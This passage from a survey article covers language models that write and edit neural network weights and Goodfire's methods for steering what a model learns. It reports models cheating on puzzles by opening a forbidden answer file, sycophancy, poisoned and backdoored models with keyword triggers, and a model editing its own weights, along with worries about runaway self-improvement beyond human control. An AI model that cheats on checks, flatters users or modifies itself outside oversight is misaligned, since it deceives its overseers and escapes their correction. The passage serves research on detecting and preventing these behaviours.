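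Deng and colleagues used Program-as-Weights to compile functions that change a text's style, as well as functions that deal with labels and data formats. But all the tests of the method involve one input and one output, and nobody has tested whether an instruction such as "be honest" would hold throughout a conversation. The *Doc-to-LoRA* paper suggests turning permanent safety instructions into adapters, but its experiments mainly cover question answering.

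### Finding out what the compiler understood

Program-as-Weights rewrites the user's description, and the rewritten version is the one readable clue to what the program will do. In one case, the original description covered splitting a line of data into fields but didn't specify the output format, and the rewritten version added that the output should be a list of strings. A user can check this assumption before running the program. The adapter consists of about 38.5 million numbers, which Zhang and colleagues describe as opaque. If the rewritten description is right but the answers are wrong, the user can't find the mistake by inspecting the adapter.

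One way to manage this is to treat the text as the master copy. *vSFT* (2026) points out that users can store and edit adapters as descriptions and generate the weights only when needed. It uses a hypernetwork to update an agent's weights repeatedly in response to written feedback. The written record makes changes easier to track, but each new adapter still needs testing.

Another way is to question the adapted model. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku, 2026) used Doc-to-LoRA to turn physics papers into adapters, averaged the adapters for each subfield, and asked the resulting models to name the field. AI judges accepted 73.3% of the answers, and none when the papers were grouped at random. Models with Text-to-LoRA adapters gave the same few unrelated names, such as "Social psychology", for every group, though Text-to-LoRA was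 designed for task descriptions, not papers.

Even with Doc-to-LoRA, the answers can include material that isn't in the source documents. When Mansuri and colleagues mixed the adapters for an Italian pasta recipe and a Japanese noodle recipe in equal parts, the model described udon in a creamy Parmesan sauce. The sauce contained heavy cream, which was in neither recipe.

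## Language models that write weights to a specification: weight-space programming

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads, edits or writes another network's weights according to a description in words, without gradient descent. Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT introduced it on 2 November 2026 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. Program-as-Weights also turns descriptions into weights, but it needs a compiler trained for the task, whereas the MIT team used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without further training. The method works best when the desired behaviour could also be written as a short program. It has also fixed a serious fault in a small language model, but this took many rounds of testing, and those tests reveal little about side effects.

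### A network written by hand

Suppose a paddle moves along the bottom of a board with ten columns, numbered 0 to 9, and has to catch a falling ball. The specification is "move towards the ball". If *b* is the ball's column and *p* is the paddle's, two hidden neurons are enough:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - p), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p - b).$$

The network has three outputs, one for each move, and these weights:

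```
        b    p   bias              h1   h2   bias
h1      1   -1    0       right     1    0    0
h2     -1    1    0       left      0    1    0
                          stay      0    0    0.5
```

The paddle makes the move with the highest output. With the ball in column 7 and the paddle in column 4, h1 is 7 − 4 = 3 and h2 is ReLU(−3) = 0. The outputs are 3 for "right", 0 for "left" and 0.5 for "stay", so the paddle moves right. Once it reaches column 7, both hidden neurons are 0 and "stay" has the highest output.

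The game networks in the MIT experiments receive the board as a grid of zeros and ones instead of two column numbers, which only requires more connections. Neuron h1 gets a weight of *c* from the ball's cell in column *c*, and −*c* from the paddle's cell in that column. Only the cells that contain the ball or the paddle are 1, so the total is still 7 − 4 = 3.

A better player moves to where the ball will land. If the ball is in column 7, five rows up and moving diagonally to the right, it would land in column 12, but it bounces off the wall at column 9. One more neuron can calculate the bounce:

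$$x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 9) = 12 - 2 \times 3 = 6.$$

Writing such a network requires no training data, and every weight has a known purpose, but the person or model writing it has to know how to play.

### Breakout, Go and handwritten digits

Takehi's team gave Astra the rules and source code of a miniature version of Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of a network in a single reply, without using tools or testing the network. Kundu (2026) lists the results in *Same Fix, Different Weights*. Astra's network scored 517, while a network trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, scored 25. The trained networks did better on two other games, scoring 88.9 to Astra's 53.1 on Seaquest and 55.2 to 53.2 on Asterix.

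Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The researchers think the trained network was probably a weak baseline, since another team reached 679 with better-tuned PPO, although that team may have calculated scores differently. To test whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, they made two new versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. A network for the normal game scored almost nothing on them, but the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515.

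The Breakout network from the MIT post resembles the paddle example. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of those six track the ball's direction, and the other four predict where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle there, with weights of up to 1,000 that make its neurons act like on/off switches. The network ignores the bricks. Goworek and colleagues had Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Users can therefore read what this network does, which they can't do with a LoRA adapter.

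The new ability is translating a program into weights, but the network may be unnecessary if the program can play the game. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher with a Python program than with a network. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31.

Networks are more useful for tasks that nobody can reduce to a few rules, such as recognising handwriting. Astra's networks for handwritten digits combined detectors for strokes, bars and loops with several variants of each digit. They averaged 49.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7% for training a network of the same size. Astra's networks recognised 74–86% of zeros and ones but only 17–23% of nines.

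For larger networks, the language model can write code that fills in the weights. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of Go on a 9 × 9 board and an empty network with 1.48 million weights. Without seeing the network play, Claude wrote weights with which it won 94%, 88% and 85% of its games against three trained networks. The network gives each possible move points for things like capturing stones or escaping capture, and at most 2% of its weights are nonzero. The opponents were weak, since a simple rule-based program also won 42% of its games against the largest of them. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), language models also write small transformers using scripts that may contain formulas and loops.

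Training a network that a language model has written can make it worse. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) tested whether training could improve such networks, using games that the language models had never seen. The written networks coped well with changes in the graphics, but PPO's first training step removed most of their success, as did random weight changes of the same size. A likely reason is that a network built from exact thresholds stops working when the thresholds shift.

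### Rough knowledge in place of exact rules

Materials science falls between Breakout and handwriting in how fully people can state the rules. No short program gives the hardness of an alloy, but metallurgists know many trends, for instance that aluminium and oxygen harden titanium. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) asked language models to write such knowledge into the weights of networks with 16 hidden neurons. The prompt named the inputs, such as the share of each element, and the property to predict, but contained no measurements.

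The researchers measured how well each network ranked materials, on a scale where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation. On five sets of real alloys, networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 0.64 and 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for the best of five simple formulas. When ranking crystals by resistance to compression, the best networks scored 0.95, but a one-line rule based on the volume per atom scored 0.89.

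The networks were most useful as a starting point when measurements were scarce. With five measured alloys, adding a written network to a standard statistical model raised its ranking score from 0.35 to 0.69. The advantage disappeared after the first few dozen measurements. Alvi and Arróyave also tried reading and editing networks that others had trained, but had less success.

### Repairing a controller

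The first network Astra repaired in the MIT post controlled a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. In a single reply, Astra changed about 6,000 of the network's 171,664 weights (3.5%). After the edit, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Kundu describes the edit as an extra path through a few neurons in each layer. The path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the original network takes over again.

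Kundu tried something similar with Claude Opus 5.5 and a car that has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. The trained network always pushed right and never reached the top. Claude received the weights, the source code of the simulation and a recording of one failed run. All five of its edits worked in at least 99.9% of test runs. Each turned one neuron into a detector for the car's direction of travel,

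$$h = \tanh(1000\,v),$$

which is almost exactly 1 at a velocity of 0.01 and −1 at a velocity of −0.01. The output layer then pushes the car the way it is already moving.

Claude also edited a network that made a spacecraft hover instead of landing. With the best of five edits, the spacecraft landed between the flags in 85.6% of runs. All five edits rebuilt a controller that comes with the simulation software and that Claude knew from memory. That controller landed the spacecraft in 80.3% of runs.

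Nine of Claude's ten edits disconnected the trained neurons and installed a known controller in their place. This did no harm here because the trained networks always failed. In a network that did ten things well and one badly, the same kind of edit would remove all ten good behaviors. Astra's path for the car, which operates only at the ramp, is a better template for a precise edit.

### The looping fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B

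Takehi's team reported its most striking result for Qwen3.5-0.8B, an Alibaba language model with 0.8 billion weights. On mathematics problems, the model often repeated itself until it reached the 32,768-token limit without giving an answer. This happened in 85 of the first 96 test responses, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

Astra could read and change the weights in Python, and it could run the model on practice problems for a limited number of rounds. It traced the looping to a direction that the feed-forward parts of layers 15 and 19 added to the model's activations. In each of these layers, Astra subtracted the looping direction from 64 columns of the down matrix, the one that ROME and MEMIT edit. A column has 1,024 numbers, so the edit changed

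$$2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$$

weights, or 0.016% of the model.

Subtracting a direction from a column can leave the rest of the column intact. For example, if the looping direction were (1, 0), removing it completely from the column (3, 4) would leave (0, 4).

The effect depended strongly on how many rounds of testing Astra could use. All figures are percentages. MATH-500, like GSM8K, is a set of mathematics problems, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the last column is the share of MATH-500 answers that hit the length limit:

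| Rounds allowed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.9 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 93.0 |
| 10 | 12.3 | 25.7 | 49.0 | 87.2 |
| 25 | 14.1 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 86.4 |
| 50 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 62.3 | 33.1 |

The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. Takehi's team ran only one session per budget, so luck may explain part of the jump between 25 and 50 rounds.

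The same approach failed on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The edit to Qwen evidently removed an obstacle and didn't teach the model any mathematics. In support of this, Kundu found that the original Qwen model was correct on every MATH-500 problem it finished answering. A user can make the same request, "better at mathematics", for both models, but it succeeds only if something removable is holding the model back.

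The fault also depended on temperature, a setting outside the weights that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The MIT team used 0.6. When Kundu raised it to 1.0, the unedited model's score rose from 7.8% to 19.6%.

### A different fix for the same fault

Kundu repeated the Qwen experiment with Claude Opus 5.5 and the same benchmarks. Claude raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 rounds of testing, to 55.2% with 25 and to 58.1% with 50. It left layers 15 and 19 unchanged and changed how the model chooses its next token.

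The first part of the edit multiplied the scores of all tokens by 0.6 or 0.68, which makes the choice of token more random. Suppose the token that continues a loop scores 3 points more than the next-highest token. At a temperature of 0.6, it is $e^{3/0.6}$, or about 148, times as likely to be chosen. Multiplying the scores by 0.6 reduces the gap to 1.8 points and the ratio to $e^{1.8/0.6}$, or about 20. The second part made "Wait", the word that began most repetitions, less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. With 50 rounds, the complete edit changed only 6,144 weights.

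Kundu then tested the first part of that edit alone:

| Edit | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% |
| Scores multiplied by 0.68 | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% |
| Complete edit | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% |

Users could have gotten nearly all of the improvement on IFEval, and more than a quarter of that on MATH-500, by adjusting the sampling settings. The rest required the changes to individual tokens. Claude may also have had an easier task than Astra, because Kundu's testing tool returned average activations for each layer, a feature the MIT post doesn't mention.

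The three Claude sessions cost between $1.80 and $3.08 in model fees. Each round of 64 problems took 8 to 10 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, and the 10-round session took 1.8 hours. Generating an adapter with Program-as-Weights is much faster, but the session times include testing.

The company Cmpnd has turned the method into an optimiser for DSPy. According to Razzaq's *Cmpnd Releases dspy-wsp*, the prototype works with any DSPy program and metric. In its tests, Cmpnd improved every decision model it tried with $5 to $10 of calls to Astra. The value of this depends on the size of the gains and on what a prompt optimiser would achieve for the same money. A poorly chosen metric is also riskier with this method, because an edited matrix is much harder to read than an optimised prompt.

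### A model that edits itself

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own 27 billion weights. The model could run code, test edits on practice problems and read its own activations. It was not allowed to use gradients or merely rescale a whole matrix, which would act like a change in temperature. Before the model submitted an edit, software tested the edit once on reserved problems, and the model could then withdraw it.

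In eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit added 0.5 to one type of bias in every linear-attention layer. It raised the model's accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, mainly because fewer answers ran out of tokens. Every session began with the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another.

An earlier session shows how the model arrived at an edit. As in DiffMean, it got a direction *u* by subtraction, here between activations from answers that finished and answers that didn't. Its first edits removed this direction from late layers and made the model worse. It moved to layer 8, tried a much weaker edit,

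$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W,$$

and kept it after three favourable tests. On new problems this gained 1.1 points. Smaller models of the same family did badly with the same tools. The 2B version made no edit, while the 4B and 9B versions added random noise to their weights. The 9B version submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27B model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise, after which it solved none of the 200 test problems. They asked the undamaged model to repair the copy and told it only that some values were wrong. The model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median in each output matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. The model limited the extreme weights in the damaged matrix and 19 others, which raised the copy's accuracy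 to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

Limiting the weights in the damaged matrix alone would have brought accuracy back to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes left it 22 points lower. The model's last test didn't reveal this because it compared the repaired copy with the damaged one, and showed 16 answers corrected and none made worse. A better test would have compared the full repair with a smaller one.

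### Understanding or search

An edit that improves a benchmark may come from understanding the weights or from trying changes until one passes the tests. Ahmed (2026) raises this concern about the MIT results in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. The difference matters for precision because someone who understands an edit can predict its effect on untested inputs. If the edit came from search, as with a prompt that GEPA finds, the tests are the only evidence for it.

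Search can't be the explanation for networks written from scratch. Astra wrote the Breakout network in one reply and couldn't test it, so it must have been able to work out how weights combine to carry out a plan. But Astra designed this network itself, and trained networks are much harder to interpret.

Ahmed tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 reads trained networks. The model received the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools, class names or dataset names. Some of its calculations were accurate. It worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of ten kinds of images, it found that four of the outputs formed a group. Those four were the vehicle classes, and the other six were animals.

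But Claude relied on memory for what the outputs meant. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, it still found the group of four at the new positions, but it named the classes in their usual order and got every pair wrong. It also mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for CIFAR-10 networks, and said an almost perfect classifier of satellite images was for animal photos. Kundu found a similar pattern with small models trained on English, Python code or romanised Japanese. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts.

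Claude was better at reading structures that researchers have already described. In each of the same 15 attempts, it needed only products of weight matrices to find the attention head that contributed most to copying earlier text.

Edits to language models appear to depend heavily on testing. Astra achieved little on Qwen with 25 rounds and a great deal with 50. The 27B model discarded most of its edits after testing them. Both used measurements to decide where to look, whereas the smaller models that added random noise only broke themselves. Two different edits fixed Qwen's looping, so passing the tests doesn't identify a single correct edit.

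*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is further evidence that understanding is limited. It has 42 tasks in reading, fixing, writing and compressing networks. The strongest models could read small networks and write working controllers without running them. They couldn't yet patch language models, or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. A model that understood a network well should at least recognise when an edit can't work. Qwen's looping may have been an unusually easy fault to fix, because it was obvious from the first test and affected almost every answer.

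Users should therefore treat edits to language models as the product of search and test them separately for side effects. The three benchmarks in the Qwen experiments are poorly suited to this because looping had lowered the original model's scores on all of them, so they could mostly show improvement. Claude's edit makes the word "wait" less likely everywhere, and it also changes how the model reads the word, because Qwen uses the same weights for input and output tokens. The benchmarks would not reveal whether the edit harms a story in which a character shouts "Wait!" To measure how well the editing model understands its edit, researchers could have it predict, before any test, which of a hundred unrelated prompts the edit will affect.

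### Self-improvement and auditing

The main safety objection is that a model able to edit weights could improve itself, use its new abilities to make better edits, and continue without human control. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports this concern, but notes that the models Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fan and colleagues consider self-editing a necessary step towards such a runaway process. Their own results fall far short of it, since the gains came from fixing unfinished answers and did not accumulate. Goworek and colleagues add that using a frontier model to write weights may cost more than training a small network from scratch.

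The hope is that the same ability will help people find dangerous behaviour inside a model before anyone uses it. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the newspaper that fully understanding the most advanced models is still a long way off, but that the day it happens would be the happiest of his life. He thinks Astra probably acquired its abilities from earlier experiments by human researchers.

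Kundu tested a simple form of auditing on three pairs of small Gemma models. In each pair, one model had learned to agree with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified this model from the weights alone in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed all four attempts in the MIT study. Claude had access to the model's vocabulary, which may have made the task easier. When also given data on which words the models attended to, Claude located attention heads that focused on the user's suggestion, and Kundu confirmed this on 200 new prompts.

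Goworek and colleagues set a harder test. They poisoned language models with 190 million weights, training them to produce gibberish whenever a secret keyword appeared. Astra received the weights of a poisoned model and a clean one as text and could not run any code. It picked the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when the poisoning lasted throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when it came at the end, which could be luck. It also identified the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 pairs in which one adapter made a model lie or run scams. It did no better than chance when the malicious adapters misbehaved only after a keyword. Astra never found a keyword or described what a malicious model would do.

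## Choosing what a model learns from its training data: Goodfire's intentional design

Intentional design is a plan for letting people choose what a model learns from its training data. It intervenes during training, whereas weight-space programming edits networks afterward. Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes splitting each training update into named parts and using a sentence of feedback to select which parts the model learns. The company has since tested pieces of the plan. Using signals from inside a model kept it from cheating at puzzles and from becoming more sycophantic, but fixes for narrower habits mostly fell short. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Goodfire itself.

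### Splitting an update into named parts

Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does simple mathematics while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time, and developers can't get one change without the other.

To separate the two, Goodfire uses the features of a sparse autoencoder, with labels that a language model has written. Software runs the model on the text and computes a gradient at every token, which shows how the activations would have to change to make the text more probable. Each feature *f* then gets the score

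$$s_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{f,t}\,(d_f \cdot g_t),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens, $z_{f,t}$ is how active the feature is at token *t*, and $d_f$ is its direction. The gradient $g_t$ here has its sign set so that it points the way training pushes the activations. A feature scores highly if it is active in the text and training would push the activations further along its direction.

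Suppose a text has two tokens, with gradients (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3). The pirate-speech feature has direction (1, 0) and activations of 2 and 3 on the two tokens, so it scores (2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2)/2 = 0.7. The arithmetic feature has direction (0, 1) and activations of 0 and 4, so it scores (0 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Training on this text would strengthen both features about equally. In Goodfire's analysis of the real text, training would also have strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

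A developer could now write, "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate." Software would find the features whose labels match this sentence, and a training algorithm would leave out the changes associated with those features. The developer could also reverse those changes, so that training on pirate texts makes the model talk less like a pirate. For large-scale training, Goodfire imagines a language model that reads a written constitution and makes this selection for every text.

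Goodfire does not specify which algorithm would do this, and acknowledges that developers could solve the pirate problem in simpler ways, such as training on the same solutions in plain English. The plan depends on accurate labels, but researchers still dispute to what extent networks have parts that people can name. Training also changes the features, so a label that fits at the start may not fit later. Goodfire considers this perhaps the hardest problem.

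### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate direction from every gradient fails because the model learns to represent pirate speech another way.

Suppose, for example, that later layers add up two numbers in the activations, and the training texts require a total of 1 where the model currently produces 0. At each step, training normally raises each number by a tenth of the remaining error. The first number is the activation along the pirate direction, so software blocks all changes to it. The second number still rises, to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and reaches 0.90 after 22 steps. The block slows the learning, but the model still ends up talking like a pirate, and the number that now produces this speech isn't the one labeled "pirate speech".

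Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper, prove a more general version for a two-layer linear network. A matrix *P* removes the unwanted direction from the activations, *w* contains the weights that read the activations, and δ is the error in the output. The weights $W_u$ that represent the unwanted input $x_u$ then change at the rate

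$$\dot W_u = -\,(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\,x_u].$$

$W_u$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a representation starts to grow even if none exists yet. It grows along *Pw*, a direction the output already uses, and stops only when the error no longer depends on the unwanted input, which usually means the model has learned to use that input again.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two of Goodfire's leaders conclude that successful methods have to change what the loss rewards, so that training no longer favours the unwanted behaviour. The episode takes its title from this lesson. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients.

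### Methods that remove the reason to learn

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, also from Goodfire, explain several such methods with one formula. Developers often train a model to earn a high reward *r* while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the original model $\pi_0$. The best model under these conditions is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

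If β is 1 and the reward is 2 points higher for pirate answers than for equally good plain ones, training multiplies the odds of a pirate answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Developers can cancel this factor by subtracting 2 points from the reward for pirate answers, or by removing the examples that favour them. They can also use steering or a prompt to raise the odds by the same factor during training. The model then fits the data without its weights changing to favour pirate speech, so it talks normally once the steering or prompt is removed.

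Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the steering version, called preventative steering. Researchers in an Anthropic programme found directions for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and making things up by subtracting average activations. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on data that normally produces these traits, such as mathematics answers with mistakes. Steering towards the bad trait during training largely prevented the models from acquiring it, with little or no loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Steering against the trait after training also suppressed it, but made the models less capable.

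*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a sentence instead of a direction. Training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, and the trained model was rarely malicious when prompted without that sentence. But it had still learned the trait. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, and so, to some degree, did prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code." The method is simple and declarative, but it mainly limits when the trait appears.

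Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a concept's direction from the activations during training, so the model can't use that direction to fit the data. This resembles the deletion that failed for pirate speech and can fail for the same reason. Fel and colleagues tested several ways of removing a direction in an image model trained to tell land birds from water birds. In the training pictures, every water bird was in front of water and every land bird in front of land. When they trained only the final layers, removal worked almost as well as training on pictures with mixed backgrounds. When they trained the whole network and removed the background direction in a middle layer, the background information survived there in a form that simple probes missed, though the probes could read it again two layers later.

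Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted material but controls where in the network it is stored. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. For a text about forests, the mask might be 1 for a few extra neurons and 0 for the rest of the layer, so that only the extra neurons learn from the text. Developers can delete these neurons after training.

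The mask doesn't have to cover every relevant text. In a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the activations. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", which the researchers hadn't routed, became associated with the same number. This helps when developers can label only part of the unwanted data. In a test where only some of the children's stories about forests were labelled, gradient routing was more thorough than filtering out the labelled stories at removing the model's ability to write about forests.

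### Probe rewards against hallucination

Goodfire's first large test targeted hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B as follows:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and a second estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the second probe flags a claim, software asks the model whether to keep, retract or correct it.
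3. Two further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction solves the problem. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for high estimates, and for staying clear and on topic.

The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that could search the web. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost $344,064.

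The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the change in the model's own answers. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes the overall result as using reinforcement learning to cut hallucinations by half. Without the probes, the trained model would produce only about 10% fewer hallucinations than the original. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to the original model, without the training, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

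The trained model achieved its 10% improvement while making almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, against 63.6). Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. The probes caught 56% of the remaining hallucinations, and the model dealt properly with 58% of those. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so some of Gemini's mistakes could count as improvements, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

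### Predicting what preference data will teach

In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presented a way to find unwanted behaviors a model would learn from its data before training. It works on preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO, a common training method, makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Goodfire tested its method on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 such pairs that was used in training the open Olmo models.

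Bhalla and colleagues run the model on both answers in each pair and record which autoencoder features are active. Related features form a group, such as "refusal". A group's score for each pair is the number of its features active in the preferred answer minus the number active in the rejected one, all divided by the size of the group. If three of a group's four features are active only in the preferred answer and the fourth only in the rejected one, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The software then compares the average score for one kind of content with the average for the rest of the data. If refusal averages −0.3 in answers about weapons and 0.1 elsewhere, the model will probably learn from the data to refuse less often when weapons come up.

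The researchers checked these predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B and measuring how its features changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation between feature groups (an R² of 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for specific kinds of prompts, explained 58%. These are strong results, but they come from one model, and the prompts used in the check came from Dolci itself. The researchers also measured changes in features, which don't always correspond to changes a user would notice.

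The method found problems that few people would have thought to test for. Some of the preferred answers went along with harmful requests presented as fiction, and after DPO the models complied with harmful requests more often. Other preferred answers praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. One group of examples rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. After training, the model added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of these links were made up.

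Fixing these problems was harder. The most consistent method for reducing compliance with harmful requests was to adjust the reward with a score for refusal. It worked on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, mostly without making them refuse harmless requests. For four narrower problems, including physics flattery and invented links, the best available method gave a statistically reliable improvement only for invented links, which were still more common than before DPO.

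Side effects were also common. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model usually used fewer emojis, tables and em dashes as well. Individual autoencoder features caused fewer side effects than probes did, but had less effect on the targeted formatting. To check that the methods work when a trait is well defined, the researchers changed the answers to 5% of the training prompts so that they mentioned goblins. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of standard tests, and all four methods they tried greatly reduced that share.

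### Rewarding how a model reaches an answer

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if the model cheated to get it. In their November 2026 paper, Fel and colleagues also scored how the model reached its answer. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown puzzles, in which it combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the file `target.txt` contained the exact number. They told the model not to open the file.

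A correct solution earned 1 point on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second and slightly less on each later one. A probe measured how strongly the activations in each attempt at a puzzle indicated a forbidden action. The software compared this measurement with the others in a group of 32 attempts at the same puzzle and changed the reward to

$$r' = r - 0.4\,s,$$

where *s* is the number of standard deviations above the group's average. (The factor of 0.4 shrinks when the rewards in a group are nearly equal.) Suppose the model opens the file in one attempt and scores 1 point, with *s* = 1. In another, it leaves the file alone and needs two tries, with *s* = −1. The first reward falls to 0.6 and the second rises to 1.3, so training now favours the honest attempt.

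The researchers then tested the trained models on chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, without any training on chess:

| Training on Countdown | Countdown: opened the file | Countdown: solved honestly | Chess: opened the file | Chess: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary rewards | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Probe on the model being trained | almost never | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
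| Probe on a separate frozen model | almost never | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The chess results are the most impressive because they show that the model learned more than to avoid one particular file. But "solved honestly" only means the model didn't open the file. In Countdown, the target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could earn full marks by learning this pattern. Fel and colleagues also don't compare the probe with the simplest alternative, a penalty whenever the software detects the model opening the file. They did try discarding those attempts, but this worked in only one of three training runs. Unlike a penalty, discarding attempts gives the model no signal that cheating is worse than failing honestly.

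A second experiment concerned sycophancy, where a simple log of the model's actions wouldn't help. DPO makes Olmo models more likely to abandon an answer when a user objects, although fewer than 1% of the training examples look sycophantic. The researchers therefore penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction *v* when it favoured one answer over another. If *s*(*z*) is the strength of its preference, given activations *z*, the penalty is proportional to

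$$\big[(\nabla s(z)\cdot v)\,(z\cdot v)\big]^2.$$

The first factor measures how much the preference depends on the direction *v*, and the second measures how strongly *v* is present. If the factors are 2 and 3, the penalty is 36 times its chosen weight. If the preference stops depending on *v*, the penalty is zero, even though the model can still recognise sycophancy.

This kept the sycophancy of Olmo 3 7B close to its level before DPO while preserving nearly all of the gains on other tests. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion weights. Filtering the data, changing the reward and inoculation prompting also reduced sycophancy, but lost some of those gains, probably because these methods depend on individual examples that show the behaviour.

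Penalties of this kind can also express conditional rules. Fel and colleagues specified that an image model should recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue if it is visible and otherwise by the ears. They applied each penalty only when a certain feature was active. Maps of the pixels that mattered to the model matched the rule.

An experiment with chest X-rays comes closest to the February proposal, because the researchers used a written question to select what the model should ignore. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, so the classifier could learn to look for drains. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 120 features and rated how far each showed something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. The researchers then penalised the classifier for relying on directions built from the highest-rated features. The lowest accuracy for any patient group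 was 33.3% without the penalty, 56.0% with balanced training data, and at least 56.0% with several versions of the penalty. But each group in the test had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The researchers also used drain labels to choose the settings, and a developer who didn't know what the problem was wouldn't have such labels.

### Silico and written specifications

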